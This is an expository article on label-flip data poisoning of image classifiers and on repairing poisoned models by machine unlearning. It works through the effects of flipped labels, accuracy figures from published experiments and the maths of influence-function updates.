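# Label-flip data poisoning and recovery by unlearning the poisoned samples

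## Background: training labels, poisoning and unlearning

Label-flip poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone replaces some of the training labels with wrong ones but leaves the inputs unchanged. In the usual example, some of the cats in a collection of animal photographs are labeled "dog" and some of the dogs are labeled "cat". A classifier (a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list) trained on these photographs will tend to confuse the two animals. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of particular training samples from a trained model with less computation than training a new one. Researchers developed it to protect privacy and later used it to repair models trained on bad data.

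### How a classifier learns from its labels

A neural network classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of an image with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the model predicts chicken.

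Training compares those probabilities with the label. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class, which is about 0.37 if the label is "chicken" and about 2.30 if it is "dog". The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits equals the predicted probabilities minus the label, where the label counts as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With the label "chicken", the gradient is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), and a step against it raises the chicken score and lowers the other two. If the picture does show a chicken but someone has changed its label to "dog", the gradient becomes (0.21, 0.69, −0.90). A step against this gradient lowers the chicken score and raises the dog score, by nearly three times as much as the correct label raised the chicken score. The calculation uses no other information about the right answer, so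 a wrong label produces an ordinary update in the wrong direction.

Stochastic gradient descent repeats this over the whole training set. The algorithm takes a batch of samples, averages the gradients of their losses with respect to the model's parameters, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*). One pass through all the batches is an epoch. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a fairly small image network for 200 epochs, which helps explain why people look for alternatives to retraining from scratch.

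Much of the research on label flips uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cat, dog, deer, airplane and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, or 5,000 and 1,000 per class. Training accuracy is the share of training images for which the model predicts the attached label. Test accuracy is the share of test images, which the model did not see in training, that it classifies correctly.

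A network can have perfect training accuracy and still do no better than chance on test data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and the same settings, the network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these results were hard to reconcile with classical learning theory, which would have expected a model simple enough to generalise to have a high training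 error on random labels. A defender therefore can't treat high training accuracy as evidence that the labels are sound, and test accuracy is evidence only if the test labels are correct.

Image classifiers have trouble telling cats from dogs even without an attacker. A network that Tolpegin and colleagues trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data misclassified 200 of the 1,000 dog test images as cats, but only 16 airplane images as birds. Repairing a poisoned model will therefore not remove all confusion between cats and dogs, so it makes sense to compare the repaired model with one trained on correct labels rather than with a perfect one.

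### Poisoning through labels alone

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses "data poisoning" for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these attacks by what the adversary changes: the labels, the inputs, or both. Label flipping changes only the labels, while most backdoor attacks change both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker typically adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training images and labels them as a chosen target class. The trained model then assigns images with the trigger to the target class but works normally on other images.

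Cat–dog label flips damage predictions on ordinary photographs, whoever supplies them, whereas a backdoor does damage only when someone adds the trigger to an input after training. The two attacks can overlap, since Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, planted a backdoor by changing labels alone. The attacker must still add the trigger to test images to use that backdoor.

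Labels can also be wrong without anyone intending harm. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) notes that experts in medical imaging disagree about what a scan shows. Standard research datasets have the same problem. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) applied a correction for label noise to models trained on the unaltered versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, a set of images in a hundred classes. For each corrected model, many of the first 64 training images whose predicted label differed from the given one looked mislabelled or ambiguous. A label flip looks the same in the dataset as an honest mistake, and the same repair may work for both. However, an attacker can choose the classes and samples where errors will do the most harm.

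Researchers usually simulate flips by changing labels at random according to a table of probabilities, with one entry for the chance that a sample of true class *i* ends up with label *j*. The flip rate is the share of the samples concerned whose labels change. Three patterns recur, shown here for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 at a flip rate of 40%:

| Pattern | Labels on cat images | Labels on dog images |
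|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flips | 60% cat, about 4.4% for each of the nine other classes | 60% dog, about 4.4% for each of the nine other classes |
| One-way flips, cat to dog | 60% cat, 40% dog | 100% dog |
| Paired flips, cat and dog | 60% cat, 40% dog | 60% dog, 40% cat |

Symmetric flips spread the errors across all the wrong labels, so the true label remains much more common than any single wrong one. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) give an example with five classes in *Co-teaching*. At a symmetric flip rate of 50%, the true label is 37.5 percentage points more common than each wrong label. With paired flips, where all of a class's flipped labels go to one other class, a flip rate of 45% leaves a margin of only 10 points. At a paired flip rate of 50%, a cat image is as likely to carry the wrong label as the true one.

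Han and colleagues use "pair flipping" for a one-way pattern in which some samples from each class are relabeled as the next class in the list, and some from the last class are relabeled as the first. In the table, a paired flip relabels samples in both directions between two classes. Flip rates also depend on whether they are measured against the affected classes or the whole training set. Flipping half of the cats and half of the dogs in CIFAR-10 changes 5,000 labels, which is 50% of the two classes but 10% of the training set.

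### Who can flip labels

Outsourced annotation gives attackers the clearest opportunity to flip labels. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the more than 14 million images in the ImageNet dataset. Jha and colleagues point out that the quality of such work varies so much that a group of colluding annotators could mislabel images unnoticed. A developer may also label data with another organisation's model, which lets whoever controls that model control the labels. Zhao and colleagues add scraped web pages, open-source datasets and data vendors to these routes of attack, although an attacker who supplies a web page can usually alter the images as well as the labels.

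Attackers can also flip labels in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending parameter updates to a central server while their data stay on their own devices. The server cannot check the labels because it never sees the data. In the attack that Tolpegin and colleagues studied, each malicious participant relabels all of its samples of one class as another, trains normally and sends the resulting update to the server. The attack requires no special skill and no knowledge of the network's design or of anyone else's data.

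These attackers differ in what else they could do. An outside annotator controls only the labels. A malicious participant in federated learning could also alter the images on their own device, but Tolpegin and colleagues assume that they cannot reach other participants' data, the loss function or the training algorithm. A label-flip attack leaves the images unchanged and requires no access to the inputs the model will receive in use. Inspecting the images for tampering therefore won't reveal the attack. However, the images are still good photographs of cats and dogs, so a defender who could attach the right labels would lose no training data.

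### Unlearning, from privacy to repair

Machine unlearning grew out of data protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws elsewhere give people a right to have their personal data erased. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that deleting a record from a database achieves little if a trained model has already learned its contents.

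Unlearning divides the training set into a forget set, which holds the samples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. For label flips, the forget set contains the samples that the defender has identified as flipped. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set gives the retraining baseline. An unlearning method modifies the existing model to approximate that baseline with less computation. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, distinguish exact methods, which still retrain but limit how much data the retraining involves, from approximate methods, which adjust the existing parameters directly and are faster but lose some fidelity.

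Unlearning methods developed for privacy are also used to repair poisoned models, but *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the two tasks have different requirements. Data deleted for privacy is usually correct, so removing it tends to make the model slightly worse. Removing flipped samples should make the model better, especially on the classes that the attacker mixed up. A privacy method must also leave the model hard to distinguish from one that never saw the deleted records, and it may need a mathematical guarantee or have to pass audits that look for traces of them. Repair does not require such proof. If the model classifies correctly, it does not matter whether a statistical test could still show that a particular mislabelled sample was in the training set.

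Some privacy techniques are even counterproductive for repair. Goel and colleagues mention methods that push the model's output on the forget set towards equal probabilities for all classes. That may suit a record the model should know nothing about. But the flipped samples are ordinary images of cats and dogs, and making the model uncertain about them may well make it uncertain about other cats and dogs.

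Retraining is also a less reliable baseline here. It is a sound target when the defender has found every flipped label, but any undetected flips stay in the retain set, and a model retrained on that set learns them again. Goel and colleagues use the term corrective unlearning for repair that has to work even when some bad samples remain undetected. They write α for the identified fraction, the share of all bad samples that the defender has found.

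### What a defender can do about a known flip

A defender who knows that a label is wrong can delete the sample, relabel it or unlearn it. Deleting the sample doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the defender has to delete it before training or retrain the model afterwards. Deletion also discards a usable image. If half the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 have flipped labels, deletion leaves 2,500 training images of each animal instead of 5,000. Imperfect detection can remove correctly labelled images too. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, 3% of the training set had flipped labels, but their audit deleted 6% of it.

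Relabelling keeps the image but requires the true label. With a known cat–dog paired flip, an image wrongly labelled "dog" must show a cat. Symmetric flips leave nine possible true labels, so someone has to look at the image. The model must then be retrained on the corrected labels or fine-tuned on them, which means training the existing model further.

Unlearning starts from the trained model and the list of flipped samples. Some methods also use the true labels, if the defender has them. According to *Forget or Fine-tune?*, unlearning often takes a few epochs, while retraining takes hundreds. Approximate methods do not guarantee that the result matches the model that retraining would have produced.

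The recovery fraction measures how far a method gets. It is the accuracy that the method regains, divided by the gap between the poisoned model and the retraining baseline:

recovery fraction = (accuracy after repair − accuracy of the poisoned model) ÷ (accuracy of the retraining baseline − accuracy of the poisoned model)

Suppose a poisoned model classifies 70% of cat and dog test images correctly, the retraining baseline 90%, and the unlearned model 86%. The method has regained 16 of the 20 lost percentage points, so its recovery fraction is 0.8. The fraction can exceed 1, for instance when a method uses relabelled images that the baseline was not trained on, and it is negative if the repair lowers accuracy. When the poisoned model and the baseline differ by only a point or two, ordinary variation between training runs can change the fraction a lot.

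The recovery fraction also depends on which test images are counted. CIFAR-10 has 2,000 test images of cats and dogs, so the 20-point gap is 400 images, and the repair recovers 320 of them. If the same repair lowers accuracy on the other eight classes by two points, the model misclassifies 160 more images there. Assuming the flips themselves did not affect those eight classes, the recovery fraction over the whole test set is (320 − 160) / 400, or 0.4.

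## How flipping labels between paired classes damages a classifier

When a classifier trains on many similar pictures of cats, their labels act somewhat like votes. Suppose an attacker flips a share ρ of the cat labels and spreads the wrong ones evenly over s other classes. "Cat" keeps 1 − ρ of the votes and each of those classes gets ρ/s, so "cat" has the most votes until ρ reaches s/(s + 1). That threshold is 90% for symmetric flips in CIFAR-10, where s = 9, but 50% for a paired flip, where s = 1 because every wrong label is "dog".

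Flipping labels to a single other class also leaves the correct label with a smaller lead than spreading the flips over several classes would, at every flip rate too low for the wrong label to catch up. Because training sets are finite, a small lead across the whole class leaves many small groups of similar images in which the wrong label happens to be more common.

In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) consider an attacker who flips each label with a fixed probability and picks the new label at random from s permitted wrong classes. They prove that the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible decision rule given the resulting label probabilities, is least accurate on correctly labelled test data when s = 1. The single wrong class can differ for each true class, so the result covers five separate pairs as well as one. The formula behind the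 proof multiplies the flip rate by (s + 1)/s, which is 2 for one wrong class and about 1.1 for nine. By that formula, flipping 25% of the labels to a single wrong class does as much harm as flipping 45% of them evenly across nine.

The formula is an approximation in which accuracy falls smoothly as the flip rate rises. With exact vote counting, neither kind of flip would hurt an ideal classifier until the true label was no longer the most common. The proposition also covers only random flips, and an attacker who chooses which samples to flip can do much more damage. Lingam and colleagues study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. On a tiny graph with 19 training labels, the single most harmful flip lowered accuracy from 81% to 64% on average.

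Paired flips did more damage than random ones in their experiments too. On CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes, an algorithm chose which 30% of the training labels to flip. Accuracy fell to 27.9% when the flips went between paired classes and to 40.9% when each new label was a random wrong class. Goel and colleagues cite the two-class result as a reason for testing unlearning on a paired flip, in which they swap half the labels in each of two classes.

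### Two reference curves

To interpret a poisoned model's accuracy, it helps to imagine a learner that always predicts the most common label for images of a given kind. If an attacker flips a share ρ of the labels in both classes of a pair, this majority learner loses no accuracy while ρ is below one half, even on ambiguous images. For example, if 70% of careful annotators would call a blurry animal a cat and 30% a dog, the share of "cat" labels on such images after the flips is 0.7(1 − ρ) + 0.3ρ, or 0.7 − 0.4ρ, which stays above one half until ρ reaches one half. At that point the labels still separate cats and dogs from trucks, but they carry no information about which animal is which, so the learner has to guess and its accuracy on the pair drops to about half. When ρ is above one half, the learner swaps the "cat" and "dog" labels.

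The second learner memorises every label. Its simplest form is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training image most similar to the new one and copies its label. Let A be its accuracy with correct labels, which is the probability that the nearest image belongs to the right class. At a flip rate of ρ, the label on that image is intact with probability 1 − ρ, so the classifier copies an intact label from the right class with probability (1 − ρ)A. It can also be right by luck, for example when the nearest neighbour of a cat is a dog mislabelled as a cat. Such cases add at most ρ(1 − A) to its accuracy. If A is 90%, that is one percentage point at a flip rate of 10% and five at 50%.

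Neural networks can come close to this second curve. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled the CIFAR-10 images as "animal" or "object", then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". They trained a network until it fitted every training label. It then classified about 30% of the test cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, although no training label identified cats. A majority learner would have made none of these errors, because most cats were still labelled "animal". The network instead reproduced the proportion of wrong labels among the cats. Nakkiran and Bansal prove this behaviour for nearest-neighbour classifiers. For neural networks, they conjecture it and provide supporting experiments.

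### Where a poisoned network falls between the curves

In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Hoang, Rana and colleagues flipped labels in both directions between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and trained a small five-layer image network on the altered data. When trained on correct labels, the network reached 90.16% test accuracy. The table compares their poisoned models with the two curves and with a third imaginary learner, which takes the majority of three independent labels from similar images.

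| Flipped labels | Flip rate | Majority learner | Memoriser | Majority of three labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 90% | 81% | 88% | 86.07% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 90% | 72% | 81% | 79.32% |
| 15,000 | 30% | 90% | 63% | 71% | 69.69% |
| 20,000 | 40% | 90% | 54% | 58% | 56.78% |
| 25,000 | 50% | about 45% | 45% | 45% | 45.36% |

At 5,000 flips the network lost 45% of what a pure memoriser would have lost, and that share rose to 60%, 76% and 93% over the next three rows. When few labels were wrong, the correct labels on similar images outweighed most of the wrong ones, but this protection was almost gone at a flip rate of 40%.

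The three-label column shows that a learner with a fixed rule can produce the same pattern, so the network did not necessarily memorise more as the flips increased. If each label is wrong with probability ρ, at least two of three are right with probability (1 − ρ)³ + 3ρ(1 − ρ)². Multiplying this by the clean accuracy gives values within two points of all the measured figures. The match is only numerical, and the network may work differently, but a little averaging over similar images is enough to explain the whole series. The last row, at 50% flips, is no evidence for memorisation because the two reference curves meet there.

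Nearly all of the damage came from the wrong labels. When Hoang and colleagues left the 25,000 flipped samples out of training, the network scored 86.86%. Leaving out this half of the data lowered the score by about 3 points, and training on it with wrong labels lowered it by another 41. Their unlearning method later regained most of those 41 points.

The flip rates in the table assume that the flips were spread evenly across all ten classes. Hoang and colleagues mention only "certain pairs of classes", so the even spread is an inference from the figures. If they had put 10,000 flips into two pairs, half of the labels in those four classes would have been wrong. Even an ideal learner could hardly have scored above 74% in that case, but the network scored 79.32%. With 25,000 flips in fewer than five pairs, wrong labels would have outnumbered right ones in the affected classes, and a network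 that averages over similar images would probably have scored below 45%.

If a model purely memorises its training labels, it makes almost no difference which wrong class a flipped label names. *Subtract the Corruption* tests symmetric flips on ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 until it fitted nearly every label. Test accuracy was 83.4% at a flip rate of 10%, 60.0% at 40% and 16.6% at 80%. Pure memorisation would give 81%, 54% and 18%, based on a clean accuracy of about 90%. The 60.0% is only about three points above the score of Hoang and colleagues' model with the same share of paired flips, although the networks and the training differ. Pairing the classes therefore adds much harm only when the more common correct labels would otherwise have overridden the wrong ones.

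A model that fits every wrong label doesn't always fall to the memorisation curve, either. The same paper also trained CLIP, an image model already trained extensively on other pictures, to nearly 100% training accuracy. At a symmetric flip rate of 40%, its test accuracy was still 76.2%, compared with the about 59% that memorisation predicts.

### When the network fits the wrong labels

Correct labels on similar images push the parameters in the same direction, while a wrong label opposes that push, so networks tend to fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. *Subtract the Corruption* illustrates this with CLIP models trained on symmetric flips, by moving the parameters in a straight line from their values before training to their values afterwards and testing the model along the way. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images and test accuracy rose first. Test accuracy then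 fell as the model began to fit the wrong labels. The straight line only approximates the path of real training, but the order matches what other researchers have seen during training.

This suggests a simple remedy, which is to stop training before the second phase. It is hard to choose that moment without correct labels to check against. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compares several stopping rules on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without the image-specific layers of a ResNet. One rule, Label Wave, tracks the share of training samples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next, which reaches a minimum a few epochs into training and rises again during memorisation. Another rule measures accuracy on held-out samples whose labels are as unreliable as the training labels. With up to 40% label noise,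 these rules gave accuracy only about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower than stopping at the best moment.

Held-out samples with flipped labels can still rank models correctly. In a task with only cats and dogs and a paired flip rate of ρ, a model with true accuracy a will agree with a share ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a of the held-out labels. At a flip rate of 40%, a real improvement of 10 points raises this agreement by only 2 points, so the defender needs a fairly large held-out set to detect it. At 50%, every model gets the same score, so the held-out labels can no longer rank them.

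Large networks may not need to stop early at all. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks of several sizes on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the labels on the cars. Larger and deeper networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting all the random labels, and it hardly declined afterwards in runs of up to 1,500 epochs.

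Because cars may be too easy to tell apart from animals, the researchers also ran a version with the random labels on cats and dogs. A random choice between two labels is right half the time, so this is roughly a paired flip at a rate of 10%. The result was the same. In a simplified model that they could solve mathematically, late decline depends on the balance between two parts of the learner, one that learns the shared rule and one that can fit individual labels. It is not yet known how large networks reach a favourable balance.

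These experiments compare different points in the same training run. They show that stopping early may not undo the harm wrong labels do to large networks, but not that the labels are harmless. For a defender with a large poisoned model, an earlier saved copy may be no better than the final one.

### Linear models and random forests

How much a model averages also depends on its type. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares two linear classifiers with a random forest on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The linear classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, score each class by a weighted sum of the pixels. The random forest combines 100 decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Khan and Abusaqer trained each model on 8,000 images and replaced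 up to 20% of the labels with random wrong ones.

| Model | MNIST, correct labels | MNIST, 20% flipped | Fashion-MNIST, correct labels | Fashion-MNIST, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 82.95% | 77.95% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 76.65% | 70.65% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 84.55% | 84.35% |

The forest's accuracy stayed close to the majority learner's, whereas a memoriser's would have dropped to about 76% on MNIST. Averaging is the likely reason, since a wrong label affects only some of the trees in a forest and the others outvote them. A single tree grown until it fits every sample copies wrong labels much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. Nakkiran and Bansal observed such copying in both decision trees and neural networks.

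Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so the forest's loss of 0.2 points on Fashion-MNIST amounts to four images. They also flipped labels at random rather than between paired classes. At a rate of 20%, random flipping gives each wrong class about 2% of a class's labels, while paired flipping would give all 20% to one class. A forest should still tolerate paired flips at that rate, but its advantage must shrink as the rate approaches 50%, where correct labels no longer outnumber wrong ones.

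### Damage that overall accuracy does not show

Flipping labels in a small class can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on that class while barely changing its overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the individual classes, weighted by each class's share of the test data. If an attack harms only one class, with share β, overall accuracy drops by β times the drop in that class's accuracy. The class's accuracy can drop by at most 100 percentage points, so overall accuracy can drop by at most β. For a class that makes up 3% of the test data, that is at most 3 points, even if the classifier gets every example in the class wrong.

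*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) states this bound and tests such an attack on recordings of traffic at intersections in Melbourne. Of the roughly 9,600 clips, 84.4% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, or 0.5% of the data, and trained a small network on the result. The network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three runs, and its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

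The 0.5% figure understates the attack, because the training set held only about 182 trucks and the 48 flips changed roughly 26% of their labels. Even so, a model that memorised its training labels would have misclassified about a quarter of the trucks, and one that learned the majority label for trucks would have misclassified none. Class imbalance probably explains part of the difference. Cars outnumber trucks by about 30 to 1, so a truck that sounds somewhat like a car has many car recordings near it even before the attack.

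A model that always answered "car" would score about 84%, so the network's 87.6% suggests little skill on the rare classes. If the network had recognised most trucks before the attack, losing them should have lowered overall accuracy by more than a point, unless other classes improved at the same time. Dahme reports no such drop at 48 flips. For the strongest attack, Dahme lists 192 flipped trucks, which is more than the training set contained. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such an attack can go unnoticed in overall accuracy, but it is weak evidence that 48 flips are enough to make a working truck detector fail.

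Dahme describes the bound as independent of the attack method, but it holds only if the harm stays within one class. A paired flip damages two classes, so the bound becomes their combined share of the test set. In CIFAR-10, cats and dogs make up 20% of the test images, so a flip between them can lower overall accuracy by up to 20 points. A mild flip is still easy to overlook. Flipping 10% of the cat and dog training labels changes 1,000 of them. If the model would otherwise classify 90% of cat and dog images correctly, memorising the flipped labels lowers accuracy by 9 points on the two classes but only 1.8 points overall. If the test labels are correct, a defender can see the damage by measuring accuracy for each class or by counting how often the model confuses each pair of classes.

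## Correcting flipped labels with influence updates when the true labels are known

Repair is easiest when the defender knows which labels are wrong and what they should have been. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues studied this case in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021, published at the NDSS security conference in 2023) and introduced paired flips as a test for unlearning. They swapped labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, trained a network on the altered data, and then tried to correct the network by calculating a change to its parameters. They were mainly interested in privacy, such as removing a telephone number that a language model had memorised, and included label flips as a security problem that the same calculation might solve.

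The method needs the identity of every flipped sample and its true label. Warnecke and colleagues leave the search for the flips to others.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's trained parameters would change if one training sample were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

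Let θ* be the parameters that minimise the total training loss, which is the sum of the losses ℓ(z, θ) over all samples z, plus any penalty on large parameters. Suppose z is a cat image labelled "dog", and z̃ is the same image labelled "cat". The method adds ε·ℓ(z̃, θ) to the total loss and subtracts ε·ℓ(z, θ). Setting ε to 0 leaves the poisoned data unchanged, and setting it to 1 replaces the wrong label with the true one. The method works for discrete changes such as relabelling because the weight of each label in the loss can change gradually, even though the label itself cannot.

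At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Raising ε a little adds ε[∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z, θ*)] to it, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of one sample's loss with respect to the parameters. The parameters must then move until the total gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on how fast the gradient changes along the way, which is what the Hessian H describes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. For small ε:

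change in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z, θ*)]

Setting ε to 1 gives an estimate for the full replacement. The estimate is based on keeping the rate of change measured at the poisoned model constant all the way to the corrected model.

### The first-order and second-order updates

Warnecke and colleagues add up the gradient differences for all the flipped samples and use the sum, here called G, in two ways:

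G = Σᵢ [∇ℓ(z̃ᵢ, θ*) − ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ*)]

first-order update: θ_new = θ* − τG

second-order update: θ_new = θ* − H⁻¹G

Here zᵢ is the i-th flipped sample, z̃ᵢ is the same sample with its true label, and θ_new is the corrected parameters. The unlearning rate τ is a small positive number that the defender must choose.

With the cross-entropy loss, the predicted probabilities in G are the same for zᵢ and z̃ᵢ, so they cancel and leave only the two labels. For a cat labelled "dog", the difference is −1 for the cat logit and +1 for the dog logit. The first-order update therefore pushes the cat score up and the dog score down equally hard, whatever the model currently predicts.

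In the last layer of a network, each class has a set of weights that multiply the features computed by the earlier layers. For every mislabelled cat, the update adds τ times that image's features to the cat weights, and for every mislabelled dog, it subtracts them. A paired flip mislabels both animals, so the update moves the cat weights towards features that cats have and dogs lack. But the update doesn't shrink once the model classifies these images correctly, so a τ that is too large will overshoot.

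The second-order update needs no τ, because the Hessian sets the length of the step in each direction. The difficulty is the size of H. For a network with 1.8 million parameters, it would have about 3.2 trillion entries. Warnecke and colleagues follow Koh and Liang in estimating H⁻¹G without storing H. Starting from v₀ = G, they repeatedly compute

vⱼ₊₁ = G + (I − H)vⱼ

where I is the identity matrix and vⱼ is the estimate after j steps. Each step requires only the product of H with a vector, which they estimate from a sample of the training data. If the loss is scaled so that the eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and 1, the estimates converge to H⁻¹G. The Hessian of a neural network can also have negative eigenvalues, so they add a small constant to its diagonal, a correction known as damping.

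### An example with one weight

Consider a model that tells cats from dogs by a single feature x, which is +1 for floppy ears and −1 for pointed ones. It gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where w is its only weight. The training set has 100 images, and in 90 of them the ears match the true label (floppy for dogs, pointed for cats). The loss is lowest when the model gives the class that matches the ears a probability of 90%, which happens at w = ln(90/10) = 2.20.

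An attacker now flips the labels of five cats and five dogs whose ears matched. The ears then match the label in only 80 of the 100 images, and the trained weight falls to ln(80/20) = 1.39. For each flipped image, the gradient is −0.2 with the true label and +0.8 with the wrong one. Correcting one label therefore changes the gradient by −1, and correcting all ten gives G = −10. Each of the 100 images adds 0.8 × 0.2 to the second derivative, so H = 16. The second-order update raises the weight by 10/16 to 2.01, which closes 77% of the gap to 2.20.

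The first-order update would do the same with τ = 1/16. With τ = 0.01 it would reach only 1.49, and with τ = 0.2 it would overshoot to 3.39. One well-chosen τ is enough for a model with one weight, but a network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the update has to use the same τ for all of them.

The next table repeats the second-order calculation for other numbers of flips. The correct weight is always 2.20.

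| Labels flipped | Poisoned weight | Weight after the update | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 2.19 | 96% |
| 10 | 1.39 | 2.01 | 77% |
| 30 | 0.41 | 1.66 | 70% |
| 80 | −2.20 | 6.69 | 202% |

The errors arise because H changes as the weight moves. With 30 flips, H is 24 at the poisoned weight but only 9 at the correct one. The update uses 24 throughout and stops short of the correct weight. With 80 flips, the model starts out confident in the wrong answer, and H is 9. H rises to 25 on the way to the correct weight, so the update goes much too far.

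Correcting the labels in smaller steps helps. If the defender corrects the 30 flipped labels in three batches of ten and recalculates H before each batch, the weight reaches 1.89 instead of 1.66. Both weights give the same accuracy, since the model predicts the same classes for any positive w.

### The guarantee for convex losses

Warnecke and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, the updated model is statistically hard to distinguish from one retrained on the corrected data. This guarantee, called certified unlearning, requires some random noise in the training loss. A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has a single minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights has such a loss.

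The error bound for the second-order update grows with the square of the number of changed samples, so larger corrections need more noise, which lowers accuracy. The guarantee does not apply to neural networks because their loss is not convex. A defender has to check the repair another way, such as by measuring accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

Later work has relaxed both limits. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gave a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the loss. The method fine-tunes the model on the retain set, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise at every step. The noise gradually hides whether the starting model had seen the forget set. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes several other certified methods for non-convex losses, including some that still use approximate Hessians.

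For convex models, *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves that a method based on second derivatives converges quickly even when the original and corrected models are arbitrarily far apart. These guarantees matter mainly for privacy, and the noise they require may make a repaired classifier less accurate.

### The CIFAR-10 test

For the label-flip experiment, Warnecke and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.8 million parameters. Its three blocks of convolutional layers extract features from the image, and its two dense layers turn those features into class scores. It reached 87% test accuracy when trained on correct labels. They then flipped between 2,500 and 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels, in both directions between pairs of classes such as cat and truck. The attack lowered accuracy by about 10% on average.

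Memory limits prevented them from correcting all the flips at once, so they applied the updates in batches of 512 samples, which meant five batches for 2,500 flips and 20 for 10,000. They changed only the dense layers, which they considered mainly responsible for the final prediction, and left the convolutional layers as trained on the poisoned data. The results are averages over five runs, each with a different random selection of flipped labels.

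With 2,500 flipped labels, both updates brought the network close to its original accuracy. The results got steadily worse as the number of flips rose, and at 10,000 neither update repaired the network adequately. Hoang and colleagues later tested the same updates on 5,000 to 25,000 flips, and other researchers have since retested them.

The comparison here is with a network trained on all 50,000 images with correct labels. This network is slightly harder to match than the retraining baseline, but the comparison is fair when the defender knows the true labels.

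The first-order update took about 10 seconds and the second-order update 20.8 seconds, while retraining took over 15 minutes. Warnecke and colleagues describe the second-order update as two orders of magnitude faster than retraining, but 15 minutes is only about 43 times as long as 20.8 seconds. In a further test with 5,000 flips, they enlarged the network in stages to 42 million parameters. Accuracy after the updates stayed roughly the same, and update time grew almost in proportion to network size.

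Plain fine-tuning did about as well. Warnecke and colleagues trained the poisoned network for one more epoch on the corrected data, which also took about 10 seconds. They recommend both fine-tuning and the first-order update for this task. This weakens the case for influence updates, because anyone who has the true labels can also fine-tune on them.

Fine-tuning's gradient for a sample also shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the true label, so images that the model already gets right have little effect on the weights. The first-order update lacks this safeguard, but it uses only the flipped samples, so a defender who no longer has the rest of the training data could still apply it.

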